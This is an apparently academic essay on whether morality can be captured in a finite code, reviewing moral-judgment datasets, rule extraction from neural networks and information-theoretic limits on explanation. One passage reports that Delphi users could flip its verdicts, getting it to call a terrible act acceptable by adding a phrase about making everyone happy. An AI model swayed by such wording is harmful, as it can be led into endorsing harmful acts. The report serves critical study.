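Every Moral Machine dilemma uses the same few characters. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used 300 short written scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

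Their system, COMETH, sorts the scenarios for each act into *contexts*, groups in which people's answers divide in similar proportions. It takes the scenarios one at a time and calculates

D = Σ p × log(p/q),

where p is the share of people who gave each answer to the new scenario and q is the share in an existing context. If D is below 0.12 for some context, the scenario joins the closest one. If not, it starts a new context. The system also merges contexts that become nearly identical.

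In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent of people supported him, 24 per cent were neutral and 18 per cent blamed him. The closest context had proportions of 59, 33 and 8 per cent. This gives a D of about 0.06, so COMETH put the scenario in that context. It found four contexts for euthanasia, five each for killing to protect and for self-interested lies, and six for each of the other acts.

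These numbers of contexts are uncertain. The researchers chose the 0.12 threshold on artificial data with 1,000 answers per scenario. By a standard approximation, with 17 answers per scenario, about one scenario in eight would exceed the threshold by chance even if people's underlying opinions matched the context exactly. A simpler sorting method found only two contexts for euthanasia, and these predicted the majority answer slightly better than COMETH's four (94 versus 90 per cent).

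At first, a context is only a group of scenarios with similar answers and has no description of what the scenarios have in common. COMETH therefore uses a language model to propose five short descriptive features for each context, such as "food for family", without using moral words. The language model marks which features each scenario has, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature indicates each context. It predicts the verdict for a scenario from the most likely context.

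Morlat and colleagues report that this roughly doubles the share of scenarios on which the prediction matches the majority, from about 30 per cent when they ask language models directly to about 60 per cent. But two of the three language models often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. The largest, Qwen3-Next-80B, always gave one, and its average rose from 44–46 per cent to 57–63 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompts. The change also differed greatly between acts:

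| Act | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen | If the context were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% | 94% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% | 86% |
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% | 90% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% | 98% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% | 78% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% | 92% |

COMETH did much better than the language model alone on three acts and worse on the other three. The last column shows how often a scenario's majority answer matches the majority answer for its context. For lies and protests, the contexts predict the verdicts well, but a reader can't tell from the written features which context a scenario belongs to.

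The features may be part of the problem. For the scenario "a father steals food to feed his starving children", a language model marked "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "snacks from cafeteria" and "during disaster" as present, though the scenario mentions none of them. It also marked "armed attacker" in the farmer scenario, although the description gives the stranger no weapon. That error could raise the predicted support for the farmer, and the extracted rule would then cite a reason that isn't in the scenario. With features the researchers wrote themselves, predictions were good for euthanasia and protests but worse for other acts. So the loss between the contexts and the verdicts depends heavily on the vocabulary of features.

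### Asking people for their own rules

A more direct approach is to ask people which rules they follow. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants said which facts about patients mattered, then chose between two patients in three comparisons and explained each choice. The patients differed in facts such as expected years of life gained, number of dependents, and time on the waiting list.

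Many participants gave rules that a weighted sum can't express. Some counted dependents only as "none" or "some", so a second child made no difference. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, the point at which they thought a patient's risk of dying increased. Two thought that dependents mattered only if they were young, and one gave the waiting list more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A generalized additive model could handle the thresholds, but it would need terms for combinations of facts to express the last two rules.

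One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. This rule fits in one sentence, but it can't be turned into a score for each patient. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. The rule prefers A to B and B to C, because the years are close, but it prefers C to A. Any scores fitted to these choices would get at least one wrong. The rule is also a poor code for a hospital with one kidney and these three patients, since it ranks each of them below another.

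Participants found it harder to describe their whole method than to explain a single choice. The interviewers showed them five strategies, and many said that giving each fact a weight best matched what they did. But they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues conclude that in most cases these descriptions did not fully characterise a participant's reasoning. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life.

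This is weaker evidence for uncodifiability than it may seem. The interviews covered three choices per person, two of them from a study in which many people had answered differently on different occasions. Some participants also confused their own method with the policy they would recommend, and the researchers acknowledge that unclear strategies may be due to too little discussion. A participant may also have a code without knowing what it is. The interviews do show that a code recovered from one person's choices may be out of date by the time she has thought about them.

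### Language models and written principles

Language models can take any description of an act as input, so they are not limited to a fixed list of features as the Moral Machine networks are. The best-known early attempt to train one on moral verdicts was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. It was trained on about 1.7 million judgments, and users could type in an act and read a verdict. They soon found that small changes in wording could reverse the verdict, and that adding a phrase about making everyone happy could lead Delphi to judge a terrible act acceptable. Critics also objected that the system presented the opinions of crowd workers as moral truths.

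In Zhou's terms, rules that explained Delphi would have to include the effect of the phrase about happiness, while rules meant to replace it could leave that effect out.

Later work tries to recover a written code from preferences. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, trains a language model with a list of written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* reverses this. It starts with records of which of two answers people preferred, asks a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices, merges similar proposals and keeps those that predict the choices best. A language model then uses this short list to try to reproduce the original choices. The share it gets right measures how much of the data the list captures. That share is a measure of fidelity only if the choices came from another model.

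That share is easy to overestimate, because the language model that applies the list has its own preferences. If it reproduces 65 per cent of the choices without a list and 75 per cent with one, the principles add only ten points. A principle such as "prefer the more honest answer" also has the same weakness as other rules over moral concepts, since the model has to decide which answer is more honest. Such datasets also usually record which chatbot reply people preferred, and length and style can affect that choice as much as moral considerations do.

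## What loss of fidelity shows about the existence of a moral code

Fixed weights for the characters in the Moral Machine matched one network's choices in 92.1 per cent of cases. The other 7.9 per cent might follow a longer code, or no code at all. Philosophers had long debated a version of this problem, asking whether a person could learn to judge new cases if there were no code to learn.

### The pattern argument

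Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that right acts must share a pattern that can be described without moral words. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong, and later applies the words to acts that nobody has classified for her. Her new verdicts are not random, and other people accept most of them. If right acts shared no such pattern, her examples would not help her judge a new act, because it would resemble the right ones no more than the wrong ones. A moral principle would be a statement of that pattern.

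The argument also relies on the truism that whether a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the shapelessness thesis violates it. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* replies that their objection is less compelling than it first appears. A complete table of descriptions and verdicts would satisfy the truism too, since every verdict in it depends on what the act is like, and the right acts in it need not share anything else.

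Dancy answered the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), a year before their chapter appeared. He denies that only a generalist can accept the similarities a learner needs. His model is a neural network, which learns from examples and then classifies new cases without anyone giving it a moral principle. *Rules*, an essay on moral knowledge and neural networks, adds the practical point that no living creature could find the relevant rule among a vast number and apply it in real time.

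Both points are about how a learner stores what she knows. They show that she can learn without a principle, but what she learned may still follow one. The modular addition network was also trained only on examples, and it ended up following an exact rule.

The pattern argument also has a weakness, because "pattern" can mean very little. A few thousand weights that sort new cases correctly are a pattern, but a generalist needs more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument seems in the end to become the claim that anyone who understands the word "right" is committed to some specific principle. Many philosophers doubt that knowing what a word means could be enough to know how to live. Without the claim about "right", the argument supports at most an opaque code.

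### How far competence extends

Jackson, Pettit and Smith rely only on the fact that people apply "right" to some new cases. McKeever and Ridge start from a stronger premise, that a person of practical wisdom judges reliably across a full range of new situations, and argue from it for a finite set of regular reasons, enablers and defeaters.

Critics object that generalists treat every explanation as a deduction from a general law. Generalists can reply that the wise person needs only an implicit grasp of the principles. Similarly, we might explain why someone reasons well by saying that she grasps a rule of logic, even if she never uses the rule as a premise.

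Schroeder's doubt that the argument assumes too much about the extent of practical wisdom is harder to answer. Bench-Capon's networks for judging benefit claims were right about almost every ordinary claimant while ignoring a whole condition of eligibility. A person could likewise judge well in nearly every situation she meets without being sensitive to everything that matters. The philosopher Uri Leibowitz regards moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in entirely new situations. If he is right, the success of wise people is evidence that the familiar parts of morality are regular, but it doesn't settle whether the rest is.

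### From a finite network to a moral code

A trained network that judges moral cases can seem to prove the generalist's claim that ethics is codifiable, because the network has a finite number of weights.

This inference depends on the network's verdicts being correct. Delphi was also finite, but a complete code for it would have to reproduce its mistakes, so the result would not be a code of ethics.

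The inference also moves from a limited set of cases to all cases. Guarini trained and tested his network on 326 cases. Anyone can record 326 verdicts in 326 bits, even verdicts chosen by coin toss. A finite code always exists for a fixed set of cases, so its existence there is not evidence about ethics. A network does give answers for new cases, but they are correct only if the moral pattern in its examples holds for those cases too.

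A list of verdicts is not a principle either. Like a supervenience function, it may include irrelevant details, and it explains nothing. Väyrynen adds that a principle has to support claims about what would be wrong if someone did it, and a summary of past wrongs does not. A network does give verdicts on hypothetical acts, but those verdicts depend on whatever correlated with the labels in training, relevant or not.

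If a network kept judging correctly on kinds of cases unlike any in its training, that would be evidence of some regularity in those verdicts, for the reason Jackson, Pettit and Smith gave. It would not show that anyone could state the regularity.

### From lost fidelity to no code

A moral code may exist even if short rules lose fidelity. The code may be long, or the rules may be in the wrong vocabulary, as decision trees are for modular addition. The search may also have failed, as it usually did with the four-question trees hidden in language models.

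Some of the loss may also come from accidents of the network's training. Another network trained on the same examples might have answered differently. Rules that didn't reproduce these accidents would lose fidelity without missing anything in the moral code.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Each hypothesis about the code predicts a shape for the fidelity–complexity curve, but something else could produce each shape:

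| Hypothesis | Predicted curve | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A short code exists | Reaches 100% after a few conditions | The test omits the hard cases, or the concepts already contain the verdict |
| A long code exists | Climbs slowly and reaches 100% well before the rules are as long as a full table | A short code in another vocabulary, or a poor search |
| No code exists in this vocabulary | Reaches 100% only when the rules amount to a table, or never does because the vocabulary leaves out something the network uses | A short code in another vocabulary, or a poor search |
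| A short code exists, and the network adds noise | Rises quickly, then climbs very slowly | A short code with many genuine exceptions |

The last row is the most troublesome. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases. Suppose a short rule agrees with the network on 922 of them. A researcher can list the other 102 one by one, and each addition raises fidelity by about a tenth of a percentage point. The fidelity curve jumps to 90 per cent and then rises in a nearly straight line. It has this shape whether the 102 cases are accidents or the most important exceptions in ethics.

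Training a second network could help to separate these possibilities. If each network departs from the rule on a random tenth of the cases, their departures will have only about ten cases in common. If the exceptions are genuine and both networks have learned them, both will depart from the rule on all 102. This check fails if the networks share a mistake, as Bench-Capon's did when all of them ignored distance, and networks trained on examples with the same gap may well fill it in the same way.

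### What information theory adds

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses information theory to prove a limit on how short a faithful explanation can be. It measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Under the paper's "complexity gap theorem", if the complexity K(g) of a surrogate g is smaller than the complexity K(f) of the network f by more than a constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If g gave the same answer as f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer.

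A surrogate much simpler than its network will disagree with it somewhere, whether the network evaluates lies or loan applications. This would happen even if ethics had a perfect code, so the existence of some loss of fidelity is no evidence against such a code.

The theorem does not show how often the surrogate errs, or on which cases. Suppose a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs and follows a short rule except on 1,000 arbitrary cases. Specifying those cases takes about 21,500 bits, so a surrogate that ignores them can be far simpler than the network while disagreeing with it on only about one in a million possible cases. Those cases might be trivial or might be the ones in which killing is permissible.

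A large network can have low Kolmogorov complexity. Some language models with about two billion parameters were trained to answer cases according to a single yes-or-no question, and one short rule could reproduce almost all their answers to those cases. Nobody can measure in general the gap between a network's size and its complexity, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function.

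Rao also claims that any simpler explanation must have some *average* error. This is true only if every possible input has some chance of coming up. For example, a rule shorter than the lying network's own matched the network perfectly on a set of 12 cases that excluded the hard one.

The other claim is about verdicts with no pattern. If n yes-or-no features describe each case and a coin toss decides each verdict, a full table takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao proves that any surrogate up to about 18 per cent of the table's length will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the cases. Rao claims the same for any surrogate even slightly shorter than the table, which is false. A surrogate could list the verdicts for 60 per cent of the cases and give all the others whichever verdict is more common among them. It would be wrong on at most 20 per cent of cases. Fidelity can therefore rise gradually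 as the rules get longer even when the verdicts have no pattern, so a rising curve is not by itself a sign of a code.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the limits to systems whose output is partly random, such as chatbots. They prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness to the system's behaviour. They replace "people can interpret it" with "it is short", which is necessary for interpretation but not sufficient. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

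expected log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of Y given X.

Here X is the input, Y is the correct output, and *perplexity* measures how badly the system predicts that output. A completely faithful explanation lets us compute the system's predictions, and we can then describe the correct output by recording how it differs from them. The explanation and this record together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description.

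For a single moral verdict, the inequality sets almost no limit. The output is "wrong" or "permissible", and a tiny program can print either word, so the right-hand side is close to zero. The inequality becomes informative if X is a list of 10,000 cases and Y is the list of their verdicts. If the verdicts have no pattern, describing them takes about 10,000 bits, so a system that predicts them well can have no short faithful explanation. If they follow a 500-bit code, describing them takes about 500 bits and the limit is much lower. The theorem therefore rules out a short explanation only where there is no short code, and we can't use it to determine whether moral verdicts follow one.

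### Strong tendencies with too many exceptions

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the task at hand. A list of strong moral tendencies would be an explanation of this kind. In Guarini's mixed case, no surveyable list could cover the exceptions to these tendencies, so a list of the tendencies is the most anyone could have. Nor, in this case, could anyone master such complex moral judgments without strong tendencies. Guarini counts the need for tendencies in favour of generalism and the unsurveyable exceptions in favour of particularism. Dancy could not accept both points, because he denies that a reason's default direction is ever necessary.

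Whether people can reason from a moral standard when nobody can list all its exceptions depends on the kind of exception. Guarini's example of a variable influence is planning, which makes killing bank tellers worse but may make lawful killing in a war of self-defence less bad, because it stops the killing from getting out of hand. People could still reason from the standard that killing counts against an act without a full list of what strengthens or weakens the case against killing. But if nobody could list the conditions under which killing stops counting against an act at all, people would know only that it sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't.

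Guarini argues that unless single features tend towards particular verdicts, a learner would have to store the verdict on every case separately and could not judge a new one. The modular addition network is a counterexample to the general claim. Neither of the two numbers by itself makes any answer more likely, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Learners need some pattern to generalise, but it need not consist of tendencies of single features. Whether moral learning needs such tendencies is a further empirical question.

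On a fixed set of cases, his picture predicts a curve that rises quickly and then climbs slowly, as a short code with noise would. It also leaves open whether the exceptions are finite in number. An opaque code exists if they are, but if new exceptions keep turning up forever, no code exists, however strong the tendencies are.

### The growth test

The way to find out whether exceptions run out is to widen the set of cases and measure how long the rules have to become. We choose a level of fidelity, such as 95 per cent, and define

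κₙ = the length of the shortest rules that reach this fidelity on the first n kinds of case.

Rao defines the same quantity for a single model and a fixed set of inputs.

If a finite code covers every kind of case, κₙ can never exceed the code's length, because the code is always one of the available rule sets. At perfect fidelity, the reverse is also true. If κₙ never exceeds 500 bits, for example, at least one rule set of that length or shorter must work for infinitely many values of n, because there are only finitely many such rule sets. Each collection of cases includes all the earlier ones, so this rule set works for every kind of case. At 95 per cent fidelity, a ceiling on κₙ is weaker evidence of a complete code, since the rules may keep missing one case in twenty.

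Suppose researchers add kinds of case one at a time, starting with promises, medical consent and war, and count the conditions their rules need. If they need 40 conditions for five kinds, 55 for ten and 58 for twenty, the principles from the early kinds cover most of the later ones. If they need 40, 80 and 160, each kind has its own rules. Agrawal and colleagues added four rounds of new principles, but they didn't test whether principles carry over to new kinds of case, because every dilemma involved an empty car and two groups of pedestrians.

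The fidelity requirement has to apply to each kind separately. With ten equally common kinds, rules could match the network on nine, fail on every case of the tenth, and still have an overall fidelity of 90 per cent. With twenty, they could fail on two and have the same overall fidelity, so the average would hide the growth that the test is meant to detect.

A harder problem is that the length of the rules depends on their vocabulary. If a fixed list of 30 yes-or-no features describes every case, there are only 2³⁰ possible cases, so the rules never need to be longer than a table of all of them, whatever morality is like. The useful question is then whether the rules stop growing far below that length. If researchers can add features, the rules may grow just because they need words for new things such as ventilators and self-driving cars.

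One solution is to count definitions and principles separately. Definitions would connect the facts to concepts such as "consent" and "betrayal", and principles would connect those concepts to verdicts. If only the definitions kept growing without end, that would support the shapelessness thesis but still allow a code in moral terms. If the principles did so, that would favour Dancy, who rejects principles in moral terms too.

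Growth in the principles would also bear on an argument by the philosopher Selim Berker. *Noncombinatorialism* is his name for the view that no finite expression gives the overall verdict from all the reasons in a situation and the direction of each. Berker argues that particularists are committed to this view and that it leaves them with no coherent notion of a reason, because we can't say what "counting in favour" means without some account of how reasons combine. If the principles kept growing even when everyone agreed on the reasons in each case, that would be evidence for noncombinatorialism, but particularists would still need to answer Berker's objection.

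The extracted rules may keep growing even if a short code exists, because researchers can measure only the length of the best rules they find, and short rules may get harder to find as kinds of case accumulate. A sensible control is to run the same search on the same cases with verdicts from an invented code of known length. If the extracted rules keep growing there too, growth in the real test is not evidence that no code exists.

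The verdicts also have to stay reliable as the cases become less familiar. The breast cancer network was right about every ordinary patient but made many mistakes about extreme ones, and rules that imitated it on those patients would have grown to copy its mistakes. Researchers could retrain a moral network on people's verdicts about each new kind of case, but if Leibowitz is right, people's own judgment also fails at some point. The test has to stop there, because verdicts about cases beyond that point are not worth fitting.

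Even a reliable test covers only finitely many kinds of case. Rules that had stayed the same length for twenty kinds could start growing at the twenty-first, just as the pupil who was adding 2 went wrong only after 1000. The rules might also grow very slowly. If they gained ten conditions each time the number of kinds doubled, no code would be final, but 1,024 kinds would need only 100 more conditions than one kind did. McDowell would then be right that no code is complete, but a code of moderate length would still cover almost any situation a person is likely to meet.

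A levelling curve would count strongly against particularists who deny that any true principles exist. According to Väyrynen, some particularists have moved towards a weaker position, on which morality may have patterns that people could state as principles, but moral thought doesn't depend on them. The curve would count less against this position, because even if a short code matched a wise person's verdicts on every new kind of case, she might reach those verdicts some other way. To refute the weaker position, researchers would need evidence that she relies on the code when she judges, which the length of the rules can't provide.
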